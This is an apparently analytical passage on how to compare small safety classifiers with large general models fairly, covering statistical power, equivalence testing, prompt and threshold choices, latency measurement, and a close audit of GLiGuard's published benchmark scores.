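Treating the two scores as if they came from separate samples would give a wider interval, from about −1.1 to 3.1 points with accuracies of 90% and 89%. The paired method is more precise because prompts that both models get right or both get wrong don't add to the uncertainty about the difference. But it requires each model's verdict on every item, and most results tables give only totals. An error bar for each model isn't a full substitute because, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out, one error bar per model can't in general support every comparison on a leaderboard.

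A test of 1,700 prompts is also too small to detect a one-point gap reliably. If the models still differed in correctness on 8% of prompts, the test would find a statistically significant difference only about 30% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 6,300 prompts. A 2020 study by Card and colleagues, cited in *evalci* (2026), found that many standard test sets in language research are too small to reliably detect the differences that papers report.

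F1 isn't an average of scores on individual items, so its interval needs a slightly different calculation, usually a paired bootstrap. A program draws a new sample of items from the test set, with repeats allowed, and calculates the difference between the two models' F1 scores on that sample. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

Both methods assume that the items are independent, and often they aren't. The SafeRLHF test has 2,000 question-answer pairs but only 1,000 questions. The multilingual test on which HaloGuard's 4B version beats PolyGuard by 0.9 points has about 29,000 items in 17 languages, many of them translations of the same texts. If every text appeared in all 17 languages, there would be only about 1,700 distinct texts. If the two models differed on 8% of items, a 0.9-point lead would be more than five standard errors on 29,000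 independent items but only about 1.3 on 1,700. Miller found that accounting for related items can more than triple standard errors.

On very small tests, a single item can decide which model ranks higher. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts, so each miss lowers recall by one point and F1 by about half a point. GPT-4 has an F1 of 100 on it, and WildGuard, which missed one prompt, has 99.5. Qwen's 4B and 8B guards also score 99.5, and its 0.6B guard, which missed two prompts, scores 99.0.

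Small test sets are fine for finding large differences between models, but showing that two models are equally good takes far more data. Hu ranked five general models by macro F1 and got the same order in all 200 random subsamples with 100 items from each of seven datasets. But even the closest two models were three points apart, and the best and worst were 38 points apart.

### When does a tie count as a match?

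"No significant difference" means only that the data are compatible with no difference. They may also be compatible with a large difference, especially on a small test, so a researcher could appear to find a match just by using too few items.

An equivalence test requires positive evidence of a match. The researcher first chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, and then tests whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. At the usual 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely within the margin. The table applies a two-point margin to three imaginary comparisons.

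| Items | Only the larger model right | Only the smaller model right | 95% interval for the gap | 90% interval for the gap | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4 | −5.5 to 5.5 | −4.7 to 4.7 | Not shown |
| 1,700 | 77 | 60 | −0.3 to 2.3 | −0.1 to 2.1 | Not shown |
| 3,400 | 154 | 120 | 0.05 to 1.95 | 0.2 to 1.8 | Yes |

An exact tie on 100 items is weak evidence of a match, because either model could be almost five points better. With 3,400 items, the larger model's lead is statistically significant but too small to matter by the chosen standard. That is a good result for the smaller model, and much more informative than saying the two "match".

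If the researcher only cares whether the smaller model is worse, they need to check just the upper end of the 90% interval. In the 1,700-item example, the upper end is 2.1 points, so the smaller model narrowly fails this easier test too.

The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could set it at 2.5 points and declare success. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study of changes in model behaviour, fixes its equivalence bounds in advance. It also runs the procedure on two samples from the same model, where finding a difference would show a fault in the method. Developers of safety classifiers could take both precautions.

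### Variation from training

A confidence interval based on test items applies only to the two trained models being compared. A claim about a training method, or about what a 0.6B model can do, also has to allow for random variation in training. Retraining the same classifier with a different random seed changes its starting weights or the order of its training examples, which in turn changes its score.

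In Na's experiments, the scores for each setup, including LeanGuard, had a standard deviation of up to 0.4 points across three seeds. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, but with a standard deviation of 0.4, two single runs of the same method could differ by 1.1 points. Many gaps between small and large classifiers are no bigger than that.

The choice of starting model adds more variation. Rao and colleagues trained six versions of WildGuard on the same data, each from a different language model. All six beat GPT-4 on prompts, both on the public tests and on WildGuardTest, so that result doesn't depend on which of the six starting models was used. On public response tests, only the released version beats GPT-4's average of 82.0. The other five average between 78.8 and 81.8.

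## Was the larger model given a fair trial?

Comparing a small model fine-tuned for moderation with a large general model that gets only instructions can help a company choose a safety classifier for its product. But a researcher can't use that comparison to find out whether larger models are better at recognising harm, because the two models differ in training as well as size.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) allows a cleaner comparison. It reports scores for two sizes of gpt-oss, a general model, before and after OpenAI trained them to apply written policies. The first column is accuracy on the internal test with several policies at once, and the other two are F1.

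| Model | Internal test | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |

gpt-oss-safeguard-20b beats the larger gpt-oss-120b on all three tests, by 2.5 to 11.1 points, and the full table shows that its policy training is responsible. At a given size, this training adds between 2.5 and 13.8 points. Going from 20b to 120b adds at most 2.7 points, and it lowers the ToxicChat score by 0.6 when both models have had the training. This is still weak evidence that size hardly matters, because the 120b model has almost six times as many parameters but uses only about 1.4 times as many for each token.

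### What the instructions contained

A general model can lose points for reasonable verdicts if its instructions leave out the test's labeling rules, which a fine-tuned classifier may have learned from its training examples.

The instructions can also differ a lot within one comparison. In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-safeguard a policy that lists nine kinds of violation, explains when it is harmless to mention a sensitive topic, and includes six examples. It gave the ordinary gpt-oss models only a short instruction to classify whether the content "should be blocked by a text safety guardrail". Any gap between their results therefore reflects both OpenAI's safeguard training and the fuller instructions. Artificial Analysis published its prompts and called the ordinary gpt-oss results exploratory, so readers can allow for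 the difference. It partnered on the work with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guardrail models compared.

A general model can also get instructions for the wrong task. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom sells guardrails, compared 33 systems, including guard models and general models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave every general model the same minimal prompt about harm. On two sets of prompt injections, a dedicated detector called PIGuard caught 92.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts, while the best general model caught 69.2%. But a request to ignore earlier instructions isn't necessarily harmful, so a model asked to judge harm could reasonably let it through. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt about injection might narrow the gap.

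Results for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b vary widely between testers. It caught 89.0% of the harmful prompts in *BELLS-O*, with no false alarms on 300 harmless ones. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, it caught 24.9% of the harmful items and only 8.6% of the profanity. The tests contain very different texts, which must explain part of the gap. The policy given to the model may explain some of the rest, since a model that follows written rules will let profanity through unless the rules forbid it. The benchmark's list of models describes the categories for gpt-oss-safeguard only as "custom", which doesn't show whether they included profanity.

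How much a fuller prompt helps probably depends on the model and the task. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) attributes much of the variation in results between prompts to underspecified prompts, which leave the model uncertain about the task. Adding labelled examples to the prompt reduced this variation most consistently. By contrast, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that 95% of Gemma 4's verdicts and 96% of Qwen3.5's did not change as the policy in the prompt became more detailed.

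That stability is less reassuring because the posts were a random sample. If one post in twenty broke the rules, a model could change its verdict on every rule-breaking post and still be 95% consistent.

### How the prompt was chosen

When Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4 with WildGuard, they tried various prompts for GPT-4 and used the one that performed best. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to have scored lower because of a carelessly written prompt.

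The WildGuard paper doesn't say which data its authors used to choose the GPT-4 prompt. If they used the test sets, the choice slightly favoured GPT-4. Suppose five prompts are equally good, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of the five will score about 0.6 points above their average. WildGuard led by 1.5 points on the public prompt sets, so this advantage for GPT-4 would make the claimed match more convincing. If they used other data, the prompt they chose might not have been the best one for these tests.

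Rao and colleagues tried several prompts for GPT-4 but settled on one, although the test sets follow different policies. GPT-4 might have scored higher with a separate prompt for each dataset that included its annotation guidelines and a few labelled examples. WildGuard didn't get separate instructions either, but it had trained on prompts related to two of the five public sets.

### Reasoning before the verdict

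The tester also has to decide whether to let a general model reason before it answers. Hu shows how different the results can be with two models of the same size. Llama 3.1 8B, which answered directly, flagged 84.8% of harmless items and had a macro F1 of 44.3. A version that DeepSeek had trained to reason flagged 16.5% and had a macro F1 of 81.3.

Reasoning may not account for all of the improvement, since DeepSeek's training also changed the model in other ways. The question format could also have contributed. Option A meant "flag" and option B meant "do not flag", so a model that tends to choose the first option would flag harmless content too often.

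More reasoning doesn't always help. Engineers at Airbnb found that it didn't meaningfully improve the proprietary models they tested, and Chegini and colleagues found that it lowered recall at strict false-positive rates. A tester who runs a general model at only one reasoning setting may therefore underestimate it.

### Refusals and missing verdicts

A general model may refuse to process a harmful text, or give an answer that the tester's software can't read. The provider may also block the request before it reaches the model. The tester has to decide how to score each case, and those choices can change which model ranks higher.

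Waibl and colleagues counted a provider's block as a "harmful" verdict and left responses with no verdict out of the scoring. On their own set of 5,507 harmful jailbreak prompts, gpt-oss-20b returned a verdict on only 4,213 and flagged 70.0% of those. Readers can calculate its score under other rules from the published counts.

| Treatment of the 1,294 missing verdicts | Share of attacks caught |
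|---|---|
| Left out | 70% |
| Counted as flags | 77% |
| Counted as misses | 54% |

LLM Guard, a dedicated detector, caught 55.7% of the same attacks. It trails gpt-oss-20b by 14 points if the tester excludes the missing verdicts, but leads by two if the tester counts them as misses. LLM Guard also flags more than half of the harmless prompts, so few companies would choose it anyway. The right way to count missing verdicts depends on the product. A missing verdict works like a flag if the software blocks a message whenever the classifier fails to answer, and it is a miss if the software lets the message through.

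In the harm-to-minors category, Google blocked about 42 of the 100 prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash in each run, and these blocks counted as flags. Gemini scored 97% in that category, but would have scored about 55% if the blocks had counted as misses. Counting them as flags makes sense for a customer, who gets Google's filter along with the model, but it makes the score a weaker measure of the model's own ability.

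### Which version of the larger model?

The WildGuard comparison used gpt-4-0125-preview, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024. The result is evidence about that version only, so citing it in late 2026 as a match with "GPT-4-level" or "frontier" models overstates the result.

*BELLS-O* includes newer general models alongside WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. The table gives the share of harmful items each model caught. All five models flagged less than 1% of the harmless items.

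| Model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmful responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 94.9% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict mode | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5% | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% | 91.3% |

WildGuard catches three percentage points more of the harmful prompts than GPT-5.2, but four points less of the harmful responses. GPT-5.2 came out almost two years after the model WildGuard was first compared with. Even the 0.6B guard performs well. These items were relatively easy, however, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content. They also took about two-fifths of the harmful prompts from public datasets, including HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests.

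General models did better on jailbreaks, where they had higher median detection than the dedicated detectors on three of four datasets, with fewer false alarms. But a newer version didn't always catch more attacks. GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% and wrongly flagged 12.5% of harmless prompts, while GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and wrongly flagged 15.9%. If a tester ranked models by recall alone, replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 would make the small classifiers look better.

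Papers on small classifiers often compare them with somewhat old general models, partly because experiments and writing take time. In October 2026, Pham and colleagues compared their 0.6B guard with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A month later, Airbnb published a comparison with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### A verdict without a threshold

The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the table also show why a tunable threshold matters. Both models flagged almost no harmless prompts, so a tester could probably have made them more sensitive without adding many false alarms. Qwen3Guard did have an adjustable setting. In loose mode, the 8B version would have caught 82.3% of the harmful prompts instead of 94.9%, and would have ranked below GPT-5.2.

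The larger model's provider may make it difficult to adjust its threshold. Hu could get a probability for each verdict from GPT-4.1 mini, but OpenAI's API doesn't return those probabilities for GPT-5.4 mini, so Hu had only the verdict and the model's own confidence rating from 1 to 10. A tester can still change the instructions, for example by telling the model to flag uncertain cases, but this is less precise than moving a threshold.

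The missing threshold is a disadvantage for a customer, who would face the same limit in a product, but it does not show whether a large model is worse at recognising harm.

### Airbnb's test of one policy

*Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* (Gibson and Elmalaha) describes a classifier that checks content on Airbnb for violations of the company's policy on pricing and payment transparency. The classifier handles thousands of calls a minute and must return each score within 200 milliseconds, because the content can't appear until the check is complete. False alarms are harmful because they block legitimate content.

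The engineers fine-tuned Gemma 4 E2B, an open Google model with 2 billion "effective" parameters, on hundreds of thousands of examples from this domain. The effective count leaves out some of the parameters the model stores. They then compared it with open and proprietary models on 10,000 examples kept out of training, weighted so that some count more than others. Every model got the same prompt of about 400 words unless noted otherwise.

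| Model | F1 | Median response time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B before fine-tuning | 0.563 | 35 ms |
| Gemma 4 E2B after fine-tuning | 0.902 | 35 ms |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | About 0.88 | About 900 ms |

The F1 for GPT-6.1 Sol is calculated from its published precision of 0.82 and recall of 0.96. At that precision, 18% of the items it flags are legitimate.

Gibson and Elmalaha also tried a 2,700-word prompt with worked examples and common false alarms. The proprietary generative models gained one to three points, which brought the best of them roughly level with the fine-tuned model. The models fast enough for Airbnb gained modestly and stayed well behind. So the short prompt lowered the large models' scores by a few points, while fine-tuning raised the small model's F1 by 34.

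The scoring slightly favours the fine-tuned model. For models with a graded score, the engineers tried every threshold on the test data and reported the best F1. Most of the proprietary models returned only true or false, so they got a single F1. The engineers report that accuracy, and the area under the precision–recall curve where available, rank the models almost identically. With 10,000 examples, choosing one threshold on the test data shouldn't inflate the score much. But the models that returned only true or false had no threshold the engineers could adjust to give up some of their high recall for better precision.

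For this policy, the case for the small model is strong. It is about as accurate as the best proprietary models, and it responds within 85 milliseconds 99% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 exceed the 200-millisecond limit even on a typical request, and the slowest 1% of their responses take several seconds.

Jev, a proprietary model that returns a probability without generating text, was the best alternative that ran in under 100 milliseconds and needed no fine-tuning. Raschka (2026), in *Language Models for Text Classification*, expects that Jev won't usually beat a special-purpose classifier on a narrow, well-defined problem, though it can handle many more tasks. Airbnb's result is consistent with that expectation.

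The cost advantage depends on traffic, because a rented GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle, while an API charges for every request. Gibson and Elmalaha put the break-even point at roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The GPU would therefore reach "1% of the cost" at about 1,500 to 3,000 requests a minute. At 300 a minute it would cost 5% to 10% as much as the API, and at three a minute it would cost five to ten times as much. These figures cover running the models, not collecting and labelling the training examples.

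The fine-tuned 2B model learned one company's policy from a very large set of examples, and the held-out examples probably resemble the training examples closely. The result therefore doesn't show that a 2B model matches GPT-6.1 Sol at safety classification in general. A company with a few hundred labels, or with rules that change every week, couldn't expect the same result. The engineers recommend a large model with a good prompt for tasks that change weekly or have little traffic.

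Airbnb's test also doesn't show that size is unimportant. Among the open models that weren't fine-tuned, the larger ones tended to perform better, and the engineers don't report a result for a larger model fine-tuned on the same examples.

OpenAI similarly says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard reasoning directly from a policy, and that training them may be worth the effort for more complex risks. It gives no scores for this comparison, but the claim is credible because it counts against the model OpenAI was releasing. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* says that reasoning from a policy works especially well when harms are new or changing, when there are too few examples to train a good classifier, and when an explanation matters more than speed.

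A company can use both a small classifier and a larger model. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select which content its internal reasoning model should examine. In some cases the reasoning model runs in the background so users don't have to wait for it.

### What determines measured speed

Response times depend on a model's size and the number of tokens it writes, but also on the hardware, the serving software and how many requests the GPU handles together. These other factors can easily hide the effect of size. *BELLS-O* shows this in its timings, because it ran the two Qwen3Guard models on a rented GPU and used the gpt-oss models through APIs.

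| Model | Time per prompt | Time per prompt–response pair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.19 s | 0.05 s |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.19 s | 0.13 s |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.80 s | 1.76 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.72 s | 0.76 s |

The 0.6B guard is no faster on prompts than a guard 13 times its size. It is also almost four times slower on prompts than on prompt–response pairs, although the pairs contain more text. Neither model size nor input length can explain that difference, so the two tests were probably run differently. Among the general models, gpt-oss-20b takes more than twice as long as gpt-oss-120b. Possible reasons include longer reasoning and slower hardware at the API provider.

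The Qwen3Guard times come from a GPU that processed one request at a time. This uses the GPU inefficiently, because it has to read the model's parameters from memory for each request and spends much of its time on fixed overheads. When it processes many requests in a batch, it can share that work between them. For 1,400 prompts, Waibl and colleagues calculated these costs:

| Model | One request at a time | In large batches |
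|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | $0.18 | $0.0011 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | $0.18 | $0.0060 |

With batching, the 0.6B guard costs less than a fifth as much as the 8B guard. But the 8B guard with batching costs one-thirtieth as much as the 0.6B guard handling requests one at a time, partly because the batched runs used a cheaper GPU.

Running one model on a local GPU and the other behind an API also distorts a speed comparison, because only the API's time includes network delay. In *BELLS-O*, specialised classifiers were about five times faster than general models on content moderation, but only about three times faster when both ran through APIs.

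Artificial Analysis avoided most of this problem by running all but one of its models on the same class of GPU and timing them on the machine itself. It used the same 450 prompts for every model and discarded 20 warm-up requests. But it sent one request at a time, which measures how long a user would wait when the server is quiet. The operator of a busy service also needs to know how many requests each GPU can handle before waits become too long.

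## What does one published results table show when checked line by line?

In May 2026, the company Fastino published GLiGuard, an encoder with a listed size of 0.3 billion parameters. The model takes the text and the names of the possible labels as input and scores every label in one pass: safe or unsafe, 14 categories of harm, 11 jailbreak methods, and refusal or compliance. The paper's abstract describes GLiGuard's F1 scores as competitive with those of guards 23 to 90 times its size. The *GLiGuard* announcement claims that its accuracy "matches or exceeds" theirs.

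The table gives the published F1 scores on prompts. The last column is a recalculation that leaves out SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench.

| Model | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average of five | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 74.1 | 86.3 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 88.1 | 89.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68.8 | 86.1 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 88.9 | 88.7 | 81.3 |
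| WildGuard 7B | 72.1 | 80.7 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 88.9 | 88.0 | 80.6 |
| GLiGuard 0.3B | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 80.6 |
| NemoGuard 8B (NVIDIA) | 81.0 | 86.8 | 98.5 | 75.2 | 81.6 | 84.6 | 83.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 73.5 | 70.6 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 73.0 | 82.5 | 72.4 |
| ShieldGemma 27B (Google) | 80.5 | 71.6 | 84.4 | 57.3 | 54.3 | 69.6 | 68.8 |

Fastino's averages are arithmetically correct and put GLiGuard fourth of seven models, 1.7 points behind the leader. But Fastino evidently ran only GLiGuard, because the other six models' 54 scores on prompts and responses are all identical to those in Qwen's report. Copying published scores is common, but the comparison is fair only if the new model is tested on the same items and scored with the same formula. Some of GLiGuard's scores make that doubtful.

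The "90 times" in the claim refers to ShieldGemma 27B. A classifier that flagged every prompt would average about 75 on these five sets, so ShieldGemma's 69.6 is easy to beat. The lower end of the range, 23 times, refers to the 7B models, which are much stronger. Fastino may also be understating the ratios. Superlinked's *gliguard LLMGuardrails 300M*, a page from a company that hosts the model, lists it at 208 million parameters, which would make the range about 34 to 130 times.

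### The two sets with no harmless prompts

Without SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which contain only harmful prompts, NemoGuard moves from fifth place to first, because its low HarmBench score no longer counts. GLiGuard ties with WildGuard for fourth place, 2.5 points behind NemoGuard.

These two sets also influenced how GLiGuard reaches its verdicts. Fastino tried four rules for combining the model's safe-or-unsafe label with its other labels and adopted the one with the highest average on the five test sets. That rule flags a prompt if the model labels it unsafe or detects any category of harm.

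| A prompt is flagged if the model detects | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average of five | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" only | 73.0 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 87.0 | 82.0 |
| "Unsafe" or a harm category (adopted) | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 80.6 |
| "Unsafe" or a jailbreak method | 70.3 | 84.5 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 80.7 |
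| Any of the three | 66.9 | 84.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 79.6 |

The adopted rule raises the published average by 0.7 points but lowers the average on the three mixed sets by about 1.5 points. The simplest of the four rules scores best on those sets. The extra labels can only add flags, and on an all-harmful set every added flag is correct, so the choice of test sets favoured a rule that flags more. With the simplest rule, GLiGuard would rank third on the mixed sets, ahead of Qwen3Guard 8B. Fastino deserves credit for publishing the results for all four rules, which made this comparison possible.

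Choosing a rule by its test scores also inflates the result slightly. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) chose a rule in a similar way for Astroware's newer guard for responses, but they also measured the inflation by scoring the guard on halves of the data that weren't used to choose the rule. The average fell only from 83.6 to 83.3. That check wouldn't have solved GLiGuard's problem, because held-out halves of SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench would still contain no harmless prompts.

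It is also unclear which rule users will get. The *GLiGuard* code repository reports the 87.7 average but lists the table's last rule, which averages 87.3, as the benchmark rule. A guardrail library documented in *gli guard* uses the third rule, which averages 87.2. The averages differ little, but scores on OpenAI Moderation differ by up to six points across the four rules.

### Which Qwen3Guard?

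Fastino used the scores of the 8B Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts borderline text as harmful. It left out the loose-mode scores and the 0.6B model's scores, although Qwen's report gives both. The table shows their averages, calculated over Fastino's columns.

| Model | Five prompt sets | Three mixed prompt sets | Four response sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 88.7 | 81.3 | 84.1 |
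| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 89.1 | 83.1 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, better mode on each set | 91.2 | 85.4 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | 87.4 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, loose | 87.6 | 82.0 | 80.9 |
| GLiGuard 0.3B | 87.7 | 80.6 | 82.7 |

Using strict mode throughout was reasonable because it scores only 0.4 points lower than loose mode on the five prompt sets and 1.6 points higher on responses. Comparing GLiGuard with the 91.2 would have been unfair, because that score depends on choosing the mode from the test results.

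Leaving out Qwen3Guard 0.6B matters more. Fastino claims that no other model in its comparison has a similar F1 at a similar size, which is true only because the comparison has no other small models. Qwen3Guard 0.6B is about twice GLiGuard's listed size and has practically the same average on prompts. Including it would have shown two small guards from different developers scoring close to the 7B and 8B ones. That makes GLiGuard less exceptional but strengthens the general point that small guards can do well on these tests.

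### Training data related to the tests

GLiGuard was trained to recognise harm and refusals on WildGuardTrain, which Rao and colleagues made by the same process as WildGuardTest. It scored 87.5 on WildGuardTest, almost the same as the 87.7 that Islam and Surdeanu's 304M encoder scored after training on WildGuardTrain. When they trained their encoder on Aegis 2.0 instead, it scored 79.0. A similar drop on WildGuardTest would lower GLiGuard's average to about 86 on the five sets and 78 on the three mixed ones.

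Some of GLiGuard's rivals have similar advantages. WildGuard was trained on the same data, and NemoGuard was trained on Aegis 2.0. OpenAI Moderation is the only mixed set on which none of the three has an obvious advantage. GLiGuard scores 69.0 there, WildGuard 72.1 and NemoGuard 81.0.

UNESCO reports a more extreme example. It fine-tuned GLiGuard to recognise 12 kinds of ethical problem, such as mass surveillance, and the resulting model had a macro F1 of 0.817 on a held-out part of its own dataset but only 0.447 on newly generated texts. UNESCO attributes the difference to memorised surface patterns, but the new test may also have been harder, because its texts were balanced across many groups. GLiGuard's own scores may not fall as far on new text, but the example shows that results on held-out data from the same dataset are a poor guide to how far they would fall.

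The announcement mentions extra synthetic training examples aimed at harm categories that the model confused, but the paper's description of the data omits them. The announcement also describes WildGuardTrain as 87,000 human-annotated examples, although GPT-4 and OpenAI's moderation service assigned many of the labels.

### Impossible scores

According to the announcement, all the results are macro-averaged F1, and the paper's captions for the rule experiment use the same term. On a set with no harmless prompts, a single miss makes the F1 for the harmless class zero, so the average of the two classes can't exceed 50. GLiGuard's scores on two such sets, 97.7 on SimpleSafetyTests and 99.0 on HarmBench, must therefore be a different metric.

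The obvious alternative is ordinary F1 for the harmful class, which is what Qwen reports. But SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts, so only certain scores are possible. With m misses and no false alarms,

F1 = 2 × (100 − m) / (200 − m)

Four misses give a score of 98.0 and five give 97.4, so no number of misses gives 97.7. The other three rules' scores on this set (93.4, 95.6 and 98.7) are also impossible, which makes a typing error unlikely. On the 239 HarmBench prompts, three of GLiGuard's four scores are impossible, including the published 99.0. Every score that Fastino copied from Qwen for these two sets is possible.

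There are several innocent explanations:

- Fastino may have averaged several runs. The average of 98.0 and 97.4 is 97.7.
- "Macro" may refer to the average across test sets. Lenin and colleagues seem to use the term this way for their six benchmarks. This would explain the label but not the impossible scores.
- Fastino may have used different versions of the test sets, perhaps with harmless prompts added. This would explain both problems, but GLiGuard's scores on those sets would no longer be comparable with the ones from Qwen's report.

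The choice of formula also matters on the mixed sets. On OpenAI Moderation, where 69% of the texts are harmless, macro F1 is usually higher than F1 for the harmful class. If GLiGuard's 69.0 is a true macro F1 and the model catches 90% of the harmful texts, its F1 for the harmful class would be about 65. Fastino would then have compared GLiGuard's macro F1, the higher of its two scores, with the other models' ordinary F1.

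### The SafeRLHF column

Fastino's results for responses contain an even larger anomaly. The last column leaves out SafeRLHF.

| Model | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | Average of four | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 87.2 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| GLiGuard 0.3B | 91.0 | 84.5 | 81.1 | 74.3 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 82.4 | 88.5 |
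| NemoGuard 8B | 81.4 | 57.6 | 78.5 | 86.2 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 83.3 | 42.5 | 68.6 | 88.9 | 70.8 | 80.3 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 71.1 | 63.3 | 79.5 | 63.4 | 69.3 | 71.3 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 62.9 | 52.6 | 67.6 | 83.0 | 66.5 | 71.2 |

GLiGuard leads the next best model on SafeRLHF by 14 points. SafeRLHF and BeaverTails share questions, yet the other six models all score 15 to 26 points lower on SafeRLHF than on BeaverTails, while GLiGuard scores 3.4 points higher.

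Low scores are to be expected on the usual version of this test, which pairs a safe and an unsafe answer to each of 1,000 questions. A guard that judges the question and ignores the answer gives both answers the same verdict, and can't get an F1 above 66.7. Lenin and colleagues found this weakness in the first version of their guard, which gave correct verdicts on only 13.9% of such pairs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports SafeRLHF scores between 41.7 and 67.0 for five models, most of them guards for text and images. One of the five, a guard with only 500 million parameters, scores 66.8 on SafeRLHF and 92.0 on XSTest. GLiGuard shows the opposite pattern, with 84.5 on SafeRLHF and 74.3 on XSTest.

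A different sample of SafeRLHF could easily explain the score of 84.5, because a classifier that flagged everything would get that score if about 73% of the answers in Fastino's sample were harmful. A different formula is an unlikely explanation, because on a balanced test a macro F1 of 84.5 would correspond to an ordinary F1 between about 82 and 87, which is still far ahead of the other scores.

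The result could also be genuine. According to the repository, GLiGuard can judge a response with or without the prompt. If Fastino tested it without the prompt, the model couldn't have based its verdict on the question, which might have helped it separate the paired answers. The weights are public, so anyone could check the result by running GLiGuard on the usual 2,000 answers.

Until someone does, the claim that GLiGuard has the second-highest average on responses is weak. Without SafeRLHF, it would still be third, but more than six points behind Qwen3Guard 8B and WildGuard and almost five behind Qwen3Guard 0.6B in strict mode (86.9).

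### A 27B model that outruns a 4B one

Fastino also measured speed on one A100 graphics processor, using texts of 256 tokens for throughput and one text at a time for response time.

| Model | Texts per second, one at a time | Texts per second, batches of 16 | Response time, 64 tokens | Response time, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 2.35 | 2.33 | 421 ms | 454 ms |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 2.5 | 19 | 426 ms | 486 ms |
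| ShieldGemma 27B | 11.3 | 19.6 | 85 ms | 314 ms |
| GLiGuard 0.3B | 34 | 253 | 26 ms | 73 ms |

ShieldGemma 27B is almost five times as fast as Qwen3Guard 4B on single texts. Fastino says this is because ShieldGemma generates one word, yes or no, while Qwen3Guard writes a structured verdict. That explanation is probably correct but incomplete. In *RealGuard*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted about 12.5 output tokens per Qwen3Guard verdict. If the outputs in Fastino's test were that long, the 8B model took about 34 milliseconds per token. The 4B model took almost as long, so most of the time probably went on software overhead that doesn't depend on model size.

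In Fastino's tests, batching made the 8B model almost eight times faster but didn't speed up the 4B model. The length of the output doesn't explain this difference. The 4B model may have processed the texts in each batch one after another. *RealGuard* reports that, with batches of eight, the 4B model took 54 milliseconds per text and the 8B model took 64. Fastino's throughput at that batch size implies 427 and 71 milliseconds. The two sets of tests may have used different hardware, but their 8B results are close, so Fastino's 4B result seems to come from a fault in its setup.

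ShieldGemma's speed figures don't quite match either. With 256-token texts processed one at a time, it handled 11.3 per second, or about 88 milliseconds each, but its response time at that length is 138 milliseconds.

The headline speed advantages, 16.2 times the throughput and 16.6 times lower latency, are the largest ratios in the paper's speed table, and both come from comparisons with Qwen3Guard 8B. With 1,024 tokens, the latency advantage over that model is 6.6 times. Compared with ShieldGemma, GLiGuard is about 90 times smaller but responds only three to four times faster.

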